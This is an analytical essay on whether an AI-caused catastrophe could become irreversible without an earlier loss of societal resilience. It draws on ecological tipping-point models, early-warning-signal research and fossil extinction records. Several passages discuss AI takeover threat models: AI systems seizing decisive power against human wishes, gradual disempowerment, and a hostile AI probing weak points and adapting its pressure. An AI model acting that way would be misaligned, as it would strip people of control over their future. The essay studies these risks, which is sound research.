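# Whether an AI catastrophe can become irreversible without an earlier loss of societal resilience

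## What the claim says and what would count against it

Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, but they disagree about whether society would have to weaken first. Some think a shock can do permanent damage only after a society has lost its spare capacity and institutional backups. Others think a capable enough AI could do permanent damage to a society that still has both. The disagreement matters in practice because a slow decline gives people time to notice and make repairs, while a sudden blow may not.

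Two historical disasters show the difference on a small scale. In the mid-1840s a potato disease spread across northern and western Europe. Irish families had been dividing their farms into smaller and smaller plots for generations, and about a third of the population depended entirely on the potato for food. The crop failure killed around a million people in Ireland and about 100,000 in all the other affected regions combined.

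In April 1815, the volcano Tambora erupted on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, burying a trading town of about 10,000 people and wiping out its language. Little is known about the town, but its pottery suggests that it traded with Indochina, and nothing suggests that it was already failing. It is hard to see how being better run could have saved the town.

An eruption like this is a pulse disturbance, meaning a sudden, severe shock. A press disturbance is a long-lasting stress that changes a system gradually, such as centuries of volcanism. In *Press/Pulse*, Arens and West (2006) borrowed both terms from community ecology to explain mass extinctions. In Ireland, the growing reliance on one crop worked like a press and the blight like a pulse, though an imperfect one because it came back in later years.

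Resilience is a system's ability to absorb a shock and return to working order. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how ready societies are for advanced AI, divides resilience into coping capacity (getting through the disruption), adaptive capacity (adjusting to future challenges) and transformative capacity (changing the institutions themselves). Transformative capacity allows a society to recover without going back to what it was.

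One source of resilience is redundancy, which means that several independent parts can do the same job, so the function survives if one part is lost. An Irish labourer who grew a field of oats beside the potatoes would have had some redundancy. Prior erosion is the loss, before the shock in question, of resilience that a society once had.

### What counts as irreversible

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. New dark ages do not qualify, however terrible they would be. Extinction does, but *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) argues that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. It would leave out cases where a small population might survive a nuclear war but live at subsistence level for good, or where an oppressive regime might take permanent control of the whole world.

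Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define an existential catastrophe as any of three endpoints. Human extinction means that no members of the species remain alive. In an unrecoverable collapse, people may survive, but they have permanently lost what they would need to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may remain numerous and rich.

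Severity and duration do not settle whether a loss is permanent. The island of Ireland had nearly 8.2 million people in 1841 and has just over 7 million today, yet Irish society plainly recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failing to recover by some date does not prove a loss permanent, and that such a claim needs a reason why restoration would stay out of reach. Greaves adds that someone living just after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not be certain it was permanent, since the regime might still fall. So the evidence on irreversibility in human affairs is nearly always indirect, and consists of how far a society fell, what it had left to rebuild with, and whether others in a similar state recovered.

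### Where erosion enters the accounts of AI catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI replacing people step by step in the economy, culture and the state until humans permanently lose their influence. In sudden-takeover accounts, AI systems acting against human wishes seize decisive power quickly.

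Gradual disempowerment fits awkwardly into a debate about shocks, because it does not need one. The loss of influence is itself the catastrophe. A piece of bookkeeping from Sienicki and Sienicki makes this easier to see. Let E be an existential outcome and C an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

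Prior erosion could raise P(C) if it weakens the institutions that prevent disasters, and it could lower Q if it weakens those people would use to rebuild. The claim about irreversibility mainly concerns Q. Gradual disempowerment can happen entirely within the last term, and in that case it makes no sense to ask whether the erosion came before the shock.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mixes the accumulative hypothesis with disempowerment. It defines gradual loss of control as accumulated disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event triggers catastrophe, which is the accumulative hypothesis. But its flowchart for gradual loss of control follows a disempowerment scenario, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive.

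### Three versions of the claim

The claim that irreversible catastrophe requires earlier erosion can be confused with much weaker claims. A crude model helps separate them. Suppose that erosion lowers a society's resilience, R, and that the society fails to recover whenever the size of a shock, S, exceeds R.

The necessity claim is that a shock cannot have an irreversible outcome unless resilience has already eroded. In the model, this means that even the largest shock (S) AI could produce is smaller than the resilience (R) of a society in good order. Arens and West (2008) make a claim of the same form about palaeontology in *Press-pulse*, proposing that the greatest extinctions require long-term stress (press) and sudden disturbance (pulse) to coincide.

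One sound counterexample would refute the necessity claim. The eruption of Tambora is already a counterexample for a single town, so the claim has to be about humanity as a whole, which is spread across continents and many kinds of environment. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible extinction causes, counts this dispersal among humanity's main advantages. It also concludes that some possible catastrophes are currently too large for people to avoid or defend against. An asteroid as large as the one that struck 66 million years ago might be one, although researchers disagree about whether anyone would survive it.

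The necessity claim therefore looks doubtful as a law about every possible shock. The narrower claim, that AI in particular cannot deliver a shock of that size, is still open. There has been no AI catastrophe to test it against, so a refutation would have to be an argument that describes a route from an AI system to one of the endpoints, in which every step works against defences in their normal condition. Such an argument is weaker evidence than an actual case, since any of its steps may be wrong. If it holds up, it removes the grounds for saying that erosion *must* come first, but it doesn't show how likely the route is. Defenders of the necessity claim also need some reason to think that S has an upper limit.

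The likelihood claim is that erosion makes an irreversible outcome more probable, or the damage worse. In the model this follows almost automatically, because more shocks will exceed a lower R. Real systems may behave differently. Long stress can remove the most fragile members of a group and leave the hardy ones, and a town that floods every few years may end up with better levees than one that has never flooded. If stressed systems fared no worse in later shocks than unstressed ones, that would count strongly against the likelihood claim.

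Testing the claim requires comparing many cases. Comparing Ireland with the rest of Europe hit by potato blight is a start, although historians still dispute how much of the Irish death toll was due to politics and economics. The test also has to measure the size of the effect, because the claim is true whether erosion of resilience doubles a risk or raises it by one per cent, but only a doubling would change anyone's plans.

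The one-route claim, the most modest, is that erosion followed by a trigger is one way among others to reach an irreversible outcome. Kasirzadeh takes this position. She argues that existential risks from AI need not *only* take the form of decisive events, and she presents accumulation as a different causal path without denying the decisive one.

To refute the one-route claim, a critic would have to show that the route is impossible, for instance because societies reliably notice mounting harm and repair themselves before any trigger arrives. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues partly in this direction, objecting that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only the feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out the conflict and resistance that would slow it down. If that is right, the route is less probable than they suggest, but the objection does not show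 that it is impossible.

Evidence for a weak version of the claim does not support a stronger one. A well-documented case of a weakened society that collapsed permanently would establish the one-route claim at the scale of that society. It would not show whether a healthy society would have survived the same shock, which the necessity claim depends on.

### Defences lost and defences never built

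The necessity claim can also be made true by definition. Any society that falls to a shock had some weakness to that shock, so if every such weakness counts as "erosion", no counterexample is possible and the claim has no content.

Mirror bacteria, hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life, are a good test of the necessity claim. ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts that a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to work towards creating them, because they would probably evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Immune systems never had a defence against mirror bacteria, because nothing in the past required one. A catastrophe of this kind would therefore count against the claim, and it would be a mistake to defend the claim by describing the missing immunity as a loss.

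A threat can grow without any erosion of resilience. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a capability-control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap can widen while human control is improving, as long as AI improves faster. A country whose cyber defences get better every year may still be in more danger every year, even though it has lost no resilience. To call something erosion, one should be able to name the defence that was lost and point to a time when it worked. For example, if hospital staff stop practising with paper records because software does the work, and after ten years cannot go back to paper, the loss of that backup is erosion.

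This is hard even with hindsight. Ireland had an earlier famine in 1740–41, when cold and drought ruined the food supply. It killed a larger share of the population than the blight did, even though people then relied more on oats and other grains than they did a century later. Irish households do seem to have become less resilient to potato disease between 1740 and 1845, but it is less clear that they were ever very resilient to hunger in general. Resilience is always resilience to a particular kind of shock, and losing it for one kind may be irrelevant to another.

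### How long before the shock

The claim also becomes trivial unless it is clear when the erosion has to happen. An AI attack might cut communications and then, an hour later, do something much worse. Cutting communications would, in a sense, weaken society first. If that counts as prior erosion, the necessity claim is true of almost any attack with more than one step.

The opposite problem arises with very long periods. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Baum's objection that the estimate leaves out how those threats would interact with the fragilities of modern civilization. Baum may well be right, but if the relevant erosion can be anything that has happened since people gave up foraging, then every society on Earth is already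 eroded, and there is no "society in good order" left to compare with.

To be usable, the claim needs limits on what counts as earlier erosion. The erosion should be well under way before the shock begins and should come from something other than the attack itself. It should also last long enough for people to notice and respond, which suggests years or decades, though any exact cut-off is a choice. Even with these limits, some cases will be hard to classify. If an AI system spent years quietly making institutions depend on it and then seized power, those years could count as either erosion or the start of the attack. Anyone testing the claim on such a scenario should decide beforehand how to count them.

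### Why extinction science comes into it

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, but the fossil record contains many shocks, only some of which struck ecosystems already under long stress. It also avoids the problem Greaves raises about observers, because a species that died out millions of years ago will not return. Ecologists can go further and simulate food webs, weakening some before the shock and leaving others intact, which nobody can do with a civilization.

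No published study appears to have applied these extinction models to AI, so the comparison between ecosystems and societies is still an inference by analogy. It is also unclear what human civilization should be compared to. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, each of which removed more than three quarters of species. Those species were lost permanently, but life as a whole recovered every time. What we can learn about civilization from the fossil record depends heavily on whether civilization is more like one species or the whole biosphere.

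People in a society can also store grain, make plans and help each other in ways that an ecosystem cannot, which should make a society harder to ruin than a food web under the same stress. But a hostile AI system, unlike an asteroid, might look for weak points and change its approach if its first attack failed.

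## Mathematical models of shocks, thresholds and recovery

Comparing the size of a shock (S) with a society's resilience (R) does not explain why a society that declines too far would fail to recover. Ecologists have studied this question in simpler systems, such as pastures.

*The interactive effects of press/pulse intensity and duration on regime shifts* (Ratajczak, D'Odorico and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of grazing from the 1970s. In thick grass, mature patches are tough and animals eat a smaller share of them, while new shoots in a thin pasture have little protection. With a moderate number of animals, the same field can therefore stay thick or thin indefinitely, depending on how it started. Both are stable states, meaning that the field drifts back to them after a small disturbance. Between them is a recovery threshold. The grass grows back if there is more of it than this threshold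 and dwindles if there is less.

If the herd slowly grows, the thick pasture holds up until the herd passes a tipping point, then declines to the thin state. Returning the herd to its old size does not bring the thick grass back, because the thin state is stable at that size too. The herd has to shrink further, past a second and lower tipping point. Ecologists call this dependence on history hysteresis. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from dry regions, where bare land may need more rain to regain vegetation than the last patches of vegetation needed to survive.

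Hysteresis makes recovery harder, but not necessarily impossible. The thick pasture returns if the herder removes enough animals. The loss is irreversible only if nobody can push conditions back past the second tipping point. Some systems have only one stable state. Ratajczak and colleagues note that without the feedback between grass and grazing, the model pasture recovers from any spell of overgrazing, however heavy or long. So anyone who argues that a society could collapse permanently needs to explain what would prevent it from recovering.

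### A society reduced to one equation

The equation below is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real society. Let x measure how well a society works, from 0 (collapse) to 1 (full working order), and let a be the recovery threshold, somewhere in between. Then

dx/dt = x(x − a)(1 − x).

The left side is the rate at which x changes. It is zero when x is 0, a or 1, so a society at any of those levels stays there until something disturbs it. Between a and 1, all three factors on the right are positive, so x rises towards 1. Below a, the middle factor is negative, so x falls towards 0.

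A shock of size s lowers x from 1 to 1 − s. The society recovers if x is still above a, so s must be smaller than 1 − a. This margin corresponds to R in the cruder model. If a is 0.2 in an intact society, it survives any shock smaller than 0.8. Erosion that raises a to 0.6 cuts the margin to 0.4. A shock of 0.5 would then ruin the eroded society but not the intact one, which is the kind of case the accumulative hypothesis describes. But a shock of 0.9 would ruin both, because it lowers x to 0.1, which is below a in either society.

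An earlier loss of resilience is necessary for an irreversible catastrophe only if AI cannot cause a shock larger than an intact society can recover from. We cannot determine this from the equation, because the modeller chooses the size of the shock. Any limit on that size would have to come from facts about what AI systems can do and how widely people are dispersed.

Erosion can also cause a decline without a large shock. As a approaches 1, the margin shrinks to almost nothing, and at a = 1 the working state is no longer stable. Any ordinary setback then starts a decline.

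For the likelihood claim, the equation shows that the size of the effect depends on which shocks are common. If all sizes from 0 to 1 were equally likely, raising a from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple the chance that a given shock is fatal, from 20 to 60 per cent. If shocks instead averaged 0.1 and larger ones were exponentially rarer, the chance would rise from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 55. If the only serious threat were a shock of 0.9, erosion would make no difference. Erosion therefore matters most if AI disasters tend to be small with a few large exceptions, and least if any that occur are full-size.

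### Pressure that lasts

An asteroid strikes once. An AI system working against people might keep going, so the illustration needs a second term, in which h is the strength of a steady pressure:

dx/dt = x(x − a)(1 − x) − hx.

The society can hold steady above zero only where (x − a)(1 − x) equals h. That product is largest halfway between a and 1, where it equals ((1 − a)/2)². If h is greater than this, the working state disappears and x falls to 0. The limit is 0.16 when a is 0.2, and 0.04 when a is 0.6. The same erosion that halved the largest shock the society could survive cuts the largest pressure it can survive to a quarter, so in this model erosion does more damage against a persistent opponent than against a single blow. A pressure of 0.2 would still bring down both societies.

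Pressure below the limit also makes the society more vulnerable to shocks. With h at 0.15, the intact society settles at 0.7, and its recovery threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for as long as the pressure lasts. During that time, a shock of just over 0.2 would leave it unable to recover, whereas without the pressure it could have survived a shock of nearly 0.8. An opponent could therefore weaken a healthy society with sustained pressure and then destroy it with a much smaller shock.

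The duration of the pressure matters because collapse takes time. Under a pressure of 0.2, the intact society declines slowly and still recovers if the pressure stops before x drops below 0.2. That leaves about 21 units of time, in the equation's arbitrary units, to stop the pressure. Doubling the pressure to 0.4 leaves about 5.5. The eroded society has only about 3 under the original pressure of 0.2. In this example, a society can collapse without earlier erosion, but erosion leaves about a seventh of the time to prevent it.

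Ecological models behave in the same way. When Ratajczak and colleagues raised the grazing rate in their model from 0.140 to 0.215 a year, the pasture recovered if the extra grazing ended within ten years, but not if it went on longer. Heavier grazing shortened this time limit for recovery to a minimum of about five years.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a rule for how long a system can stay beyond a tipping point and still return. If R is now the furthest distance past the tipping point, t the time spent beyond it and d a constant for the system in question, the system escapes as long as

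d × R × t² ≤ 16, approximately.

Going four times as far past the tipping point halves the time available to return without permanent change. One test of this rule used a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the planet reflects too much sunlight. An overshoot of 0.02 lasting 11 units of time did no permanent harm, while one of 0.03 lasting 13.3 units ended the monsoon. The rule assumes that conditions change slowly and pass the tipping point by only a little. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) found that for larger overshoots the time available shrinks faster, at most in inverse proportion to the overshoot.

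Once x is below a, ending the pressure no longer helps, and the society needs outside help to get back above the threshold. A ruined region can get food, settlers and technical knowledge from its neighbours, which may be one reason regional disasters are so often temporary, but humanity as a whole has no outside source of help.

However, a single x doesn't represent the many places where people live. Ratajczak and colleagues also simulated a landscape of connected patches. Every patch recovered after short periods of heavy grazing, but beyond a certain duration a growing share of the landscape changed state. They saw a similar patchwork in a field experiment that brought back frequent fires when a grassland was about halfway to becoming shrubland. If societies are like this, a global disaster might ruin some regions and leave others able to help, unless it reached all of them at once.

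### Slow recovery as a warning

The equation also suggests a way to detect erosion before any large shock arrives. Suppose a minor setback leaves the society slightly short of full working order, at x = 1 − u, where u is small. The equation then reduces to

du/dt ≈ −(1 − a)u,

so the shortfall shrinks at the rate 1 − a. This is the same number as the largest survivable shock, which means that someone could learn about the margin for a disaster by timing recovery from small troubles. With a at 0.2, half of a small shortfall is gone after 0.87 units of time. With a at 0.6 it takes twice as long.

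This effect is called critical slowing down. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the recovery rate falls to zero as a system approaches a tipping point of the kind the pasture has, and in realistic models it often falls almost in proportion to the remaining margin. Disturbing a real society to see how fast it recovers would be impractical, but small disturbances happen all the time. When recovery is slow, today's state resembles yesterday's more closely, and the effects of successive disturbances accumulate. Researchers therefore look for rising autocorrelation (the resemblance between successive measurements) and rising variance. If a small random disturbance hit the imaginary society once per unit of time, erosion from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the autocorrelation from 0.45 to 0.67 and the variance by about 45 per cent.

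There is some evidence that rising autocorrelation can warn of an abrupt change. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, in which autocorrelation rose before every one.

But the return rate depends on a and gives no information about s. An intact society recovers from small disturbances at the healthy rate of 0.8 until the moment a shock of 0.9 hits. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, distinguish four ways a system can tip and expect recovery to slow beforehand in only one, the gradual approach to a tipping point. Recovery doesn't slow before a large shock, or before a run of random fluctuations that happens to push a stable system past its threshold.

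The remaining mechanism is change that comes too fast. A system that could function under each new set of conditions may still collapse, without prior erosion of resilience, because it cannot adjust quickly enough. This seems especially relevant to AI. For example, a country might be able to absorb the automation of most office work over forty years but not over four.

Even where slowing down should occur, using it to predict collapse has proved difficult. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long records from nine lakes, treating plant and animal plankton separately. They found only four shifts that looked like true tipping points. The best type of indicator classified 59 per cent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50 per cent, the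 accuracy expected from guessing. One version of a machine-learning model detected about nine in ten real transitions, but it also gave false warnings for at least four in five of the records without a transition.

Honeybee hives provide a more controlled test. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five mite-infested hives, all of which collapsed, with five treated hives that survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every twenty minutes. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1, the warning signs, variance and autocorrelation, scored 0.53 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.66. Ten hives are too few to make these scores precise, but the warning signs also did poorly in simulations. With one year of data they never became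 reliably detectable, and with unrealistically long records they took about 1,600 days to emerge, while mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony within a year or two.

Some of the early successes may also be partly due to how researchers chose their cases. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that tipped purely by chance, with no gradual loss of stability. When they examined only the systems that had tipped, the usual statistics gave false warnings more often than they should have. Studying only civilizations that collapsed carries the same risk of finding false warning signs. False alarms are a problem even without this selection. In a simulation reported in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance-based indicator set to catch 90 per cent of real transitions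 had a false-alarm rate of 49 per cent.

The warning signs can also reverse. In the equation, the return rate equals the margin, but in other systems the two are not linked this way. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which the range of safe states narrows while the pull back towards the centre strengthens. Small disturbances then fade faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall as the danger rises. Something like this could happen in a company that hands its repairs to an AI system. Minor faults might be fixed in seconds, so its records would look better every year, while fewer and fewer people were able to cope with a major failure.

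*Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review of models that combine people and their environment, reports that adding a social system can weaken the usual warning signals of a shift. It also reports that in many of these models, data about the people predicted a shift much better than data about the environment did. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to monitor a society, though nobody has shown that it works for the kind of resilience loss AI might cause.

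### From catastrophe to permanent loss

The formula from Sienicki and Sienicki multiplies the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 1 − Q, the chance that it proves permanent, and then adds the chance of the routes that involve no catastrophe. In the illustration, 1 − Q is the chance that a shock big enough to count as a catastrophe is also bigger than 1 − a. Erosion raises a, which lowers this threshold and so increases 1 − Q.

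The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability and does not assume that prevention and recovery are independent. For instance, a competent government may both make a catastrophe less likely and help people rebuild after one. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for the formula. They sketch scores for several routes to catastrophe but say that the scores are uncalibrated and cannot be converted into probabilities.

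Judging resilience by the share of catastrophes that are recoverable can be misleading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 20 of those catastrophes are permanent. A new safety measure then prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the permanent ones, leaving 20 recoverable and 15 permanent. The recoverable share has dropped from 80 to 57 per cent, which looks like a loss of resilience, yet the risk of a permanent catastrophe has fallen from 2 to 1.5 per cent.

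The equation also helps to explain why a long failure to recover does not prove that a loss is permanent. Suppose two societies have the same threshold, a = 0.2, and a shock knocks one down to 0.21 and the other to 0.19. The first will recover fully and the second will collapse, but both will move slowly at first. Their distance from the threshold takes more than four units of time to double, whereas a small dip from full working order halves in less than one. The two societies would therefore look almost the same for a long while, and an observer with imperfect data could easily confuse them.

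### Numbers nobody has measured

The values 0.2 and 0.6 are invented, and there are no measured values to replace them. Kasirzadeh draws on the tipping-point literature, including the work of Scheffer and colleagues, to argue that AI harms could push society past critical thresholds. She leaves the values of those thresholds and the detailed mathematics outside the scope of her paper. Her argument gives a reason to think that thresholds may exist, but it doesn't show how far away they are.

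It is not certain that alternative stable states exist. Lakes are a textbook example, yet O'Brien and colleagues cite studies that did not consistently find more than one stable state in lakes or in ecosystems generally. Researchers have been overconfident about similar mathematics before. In the 1970s they applied catastrophe theory to all sorts of sudden change, but it fell out of use after severe criticism of its methods, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recount.

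The equation also treats the threshold a as fixed during a crisis. People who see trouble coming may ration food, retrain staff or ask for help, any of which could lower the threshold while x is still falling. Panic or civil war could raise it. A hostile AI system could also adapt by increasing the pressure whenever the society began to recover. If the society or the AI system adapts, the simple limits on h no longer hold.

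A single x cannot represent all three existential endpoints either. A world in which everyone is rich and AI systems make every important decision would score close to 1 for working order, even if people had permanently lost control of their future. If x measured human influence instead, a would be a different threshold with different causes, and evidence about famines or failed power grids would be of little use in studying it. Simulated food webs avoid part of this problem by tracking many species at once, but their thresholds are for species survival.

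Testing the necessity claim with a model like this would also require measuring shocks and margins on the same scale, and no such scale exists yet.

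## Extinction rates when long stress and sudden shock coincide

Researchers have no common scale for shocks and margins, but they can sort intervals in the fossil record into those with a long stress, a sudden shock, both or neither, and compare how many kinds of animal died out in each.

Arens and West did this for 73 stages or substages of the Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, which cover roughly the last 252 million years. (A stage is a span of time that geologists define by its fossils.) They measured press by flood volcanism, in which lava pours out over a whole region, often for hundreds of thousands of years. They measured pulse by asteroid and comet impacts. For each interval they took the percentage of genera, or groups of closely related species, that died out.

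Elevated extinction was most common in intervals that had both volcanism and an impact. Neither one alone made it significantly more common. The size of the eruption or crater did not predict how much died out, except that wider craters went with heavier losses when an impact coincided with volcanism. Arens and West cite the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, so a single enormous extinction cannot dominate a comparison. Based on these results, they propose that the greatest extinctions require both a press and a pulse.

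An earlier version, which Arens and West presented at a conference in 2006, went back further, to 488 million years ago, and used a different measure, the average share of marine genera lost per million years. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *New theory of mass extinction sheds light on Earth's cataclysmic past* (2006), stages with neither kind of disaster lost 8.2 per cent, stages with impacts alone lost 7.3 per cent, and stages with volcanism alone lost 8.3 per cent. These three averages were statistically indistinguishable, but stages with both lost 12.8 per cent.

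If the separate effects of volcanism and impacts had added together, the stages with both should have lost about 7.4 per cent (8.2, minus 0.9 for impacts, plus 0.1 for volcanism). The actual figure is much higher, as one would expect if long stress leaves ecosystems less able to withstand a shock. This is some of the best fossil evidence for the likelihood claim.

Both measures have a weakness. An average rate can hide a catastrophe inside a long stage. Green, Renne and Keller (2022), in *Continental flood basalts drive Phanerozoic extinctions*, estimate that 41.9 per cent of genera were lost at the end of the Cretaceous. Spread over the 6.1 million years of the last Cretaceous stage, that is 6.9 per cent per million years, less than the 2006 average for stages with no disaster. (The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different fossil databases.) Percentages avoid this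 problem, but a longer interval leaves more time both for ordinary extinctions and for an impact and an eruption to occur. Intervals with both disasters could therefore show higher losses even if the disasters were harmless. Both measures gave the same answer, which is reassuring, although they rely on many of the same events.

### From "most often together" to "required"

Extinction rates could be highest when long stress (press) and sudden shock (pulse) coincide even if they aren't both required. Similarly, car crashes may be most frequent when the road is icy and the driver is drunk, but drunk drivers also crash on dry roads. To say that both press and pulse are required, Arens and West have to rely on their finding that neither had a significant effect alone, and a real effect is easy to miss with few cases.

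Suppose, using invented numbers, that volcanism alone doubled the chance of elevated extinction from 20 to 40 per cent. Suppose also that the record held ten intervals with volcanism alone and 45 quiet intervals, nine of which had elevated extinction. The difference would be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard choice, only if at least six of the ten volcanic intervals had elevated extinction. That would happen about one time in six, so researchers would usually miss the doubling.

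The 2008 data also include only two of the five largest mass extinctions, because the other three, the Late Ordovician, Late Devonian and end-Permian, came before the Mesozoic. In a withdrawn 2009 conference abstract, Arens and West explain that the records of volcanism and impacts are most complete for the later eras. That is a sensible reason to start with those eras, but their proposal also covers the earlier extinctions. According to the Geological Society of London, four of the five have a matching flood eruption, but only the end-Cretaceous extinction has a direct age link to an impact.

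The only giant impact that undoubtedly struck during a major flood eruption also left the largest well-dated crater of the last 300 million years. That crater, Chicxulub in Mexico, is about 180 kilometres wide, while the next largest, Popigai in Siberia and Manicouagan in Canada, are about 100. The impact may have been so deadly because ecosystems were already under stress or because it was so large, and it is hard to tell which from the crater record. Chicxulub may also account for much of the link between crater size and extinction, since that link appears only in the few intervals with both an impact and a flood eruption.

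A model can produce the same pattern without the strict requirement. *Limits to biodiversity cycles from a unified model of mass-extinction events* (Feulner, 2011) models the extinction rate as the sum of a background rate, a slow periodic stress and random events such as eruptions and impacts. A mass extinction happens when the total crosses a threshold. A large enough event can push the total over the threshold by itself, but a moderate one does so only when combined with the periodic stress. Including the periodic stress improved the model's fit to marine fossil data, but its contribution was small compared with those of eruptions and impacts.

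### Few coincidences and uncertain dates

The best argument that mass extinctions need more than one cause is that single causes often did little. In *Volcanism, impact and mass extinctions*, White and Saunders (2005) point out that large impacts and flood eruptions are both much more frequent than mass extinctions, and they doubt that either alone could explain the largest ones. But the two rarely coincide. BBC News reported that, by their calculation, impacts and flood eruptions should have overlapped about three times in the last 300 million years. With so few cases, revising the date of one event can change the result.

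Dates in this field are often revised. Green and colleagues recount that researchers once suspected the Manicouagan impact of causing the end-Triassic extinction, until better dating showed that the impact came about 14 million years before it. The 73 intervals that Arens and West used average about 3.5 million years each, so an impact and an eruption can fall in the same interval without affecting the same animals. A shared interval also doesn't show whether the press came before the pulse.

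The dates of disasters and mass extinctions can match by chance. In *Correlating 300 million years of catastrophes*, Ivanov (2024) compared five precise random dates with thirty less precise ones and found three matches. Ivanov therefore compared the overlap between the real dates with the overlap in many sets of random dates. Over the last 300 million years, mass extinctions matched both giant impacts and continental flood eruptions far better than chance would explain. Impacts and eruptions did not match each other, so neither seems to cause the other.

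Ivanov also counted peaks in atmospheric carbon dioxide as a third possible cause, and found that extinctions were worse when more causes coincided. Extinctions that coincided with one cause removed 20 per cent of genera or less, those with two removed more than 40 per cent, and the two worst coincided with all three. This supports the likelihood claim, but the list contains only nine mass extinctions, and for one of the two worst, the match with all three causes depends on a poorly dated crater.

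Researchers also miss many impacts, because most asteroids land in the sea and the sea floor eventually sinks back into the Earth with any craters on it. Some intervals that seem quiet, or seem to have had only volcanism, probably had an undiscovered impact. Published sizes for known craters can also differ greatly. One compilation lists the Chesapeake Bay crater as 85 kilometres wide and another lists it as 40. Errors like these usually make groups look more alike than they were, so they could have hidden an effect of impacts alone.

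### Volcanism on its own

Using a different method, Green and colleagues found that volcanism does matter without an impact. They compared the dates of flood eruptions with the ends of geological stages, when many species tend to disappear, then repeated the comparison with about 100 million lists of random dates in place of the stage ends. Only about one random list in 16,000 matched the eruptions as well as the real stage ends did. When they left out the five eruptions that coincide with great mass extinctions, the figure was still about one in 10,000. Impacts matched the stage ends better than chance only when Chicxulub was included.

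In *Correlation of the largest craters, stratigraphic impact signatures, and extinction events*, Rampino and Caldeira match four of the six largest craters of the last 250 million years to extinctions 36, 66 and 145 million years ago, and they reject chance with 99.96 per cent confidence. Green and colleagues object that two of the four, Popigai and Chesapeake Bay, formed measurably before the nearest stage boundary and do not seem to have caused much extinction.

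*Comparison of the ages of large-body impacts, flood-basalt eruptions, ocean-anoxic events* (Rampino and Caldeira, 2018) found that at least 10 of 11 extinction events in the last 260 million years coincide with a large crater *or* a flood eruption. If one cause is enough for most of these events, extinction does not generally require both, though the very largest extinctions might.

Green and colleagues also suggest why many flood eruptions did little harm. The number of genera that died out correlates poorly with the total volume of lava, as Arens and West also found, but strongly with the volume erupted per year. Among a handful of well-dated eruptions, this rate accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in extinction. Green and colleagues conclude that the speed of the eruption mattered more than the prior climate and stability of ecosystems. If so, erosion may increase the damage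 from a shock, but the intensity of the shock matters more.

Wang and Bush, in *Adjusting global extinction rates to account for taxonomic susceptibility*, looked more directly at how vulnerable marine life was before each extinction. They estimated how prone each class of animal was to extinction, then used this to estimate how vulnerable the mix of classes was in each time interval. Mass extinctions did not generally happen when the mix was unusually vulnerable. However, the method considers which classes were alive but not how healthy they were, so it would miss a stress that weakened every class equally.

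### The end-Permian extinction

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was the worst of all. It coincided with an enormous flood eruption, the Siberian Traps, whose magma also heated coal beds, which released still more carbon dioxide. No accepted impact coincides with the extinction. The usual candidate is the Araguainha crater in Brazil, which is only about 40 kilometres wide and has three published ages between 251.5 and 259 million years. Ivanov adds that rocks from the time of the extinction show no raised levels of the platinum-group metals expected from an impact.

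Arens and West accept that volcanism and impacts cannot explain every interval of elevated extinction. They therefore offer a broader version of the hypothesis, in which changes in climate and sea level also count as presses, and the spread of oxygen-poor seawater counts as a pulse. The end-Permian extinction can fit this version, with volcanism and warming as the press and loss of oxygen as the pulse.

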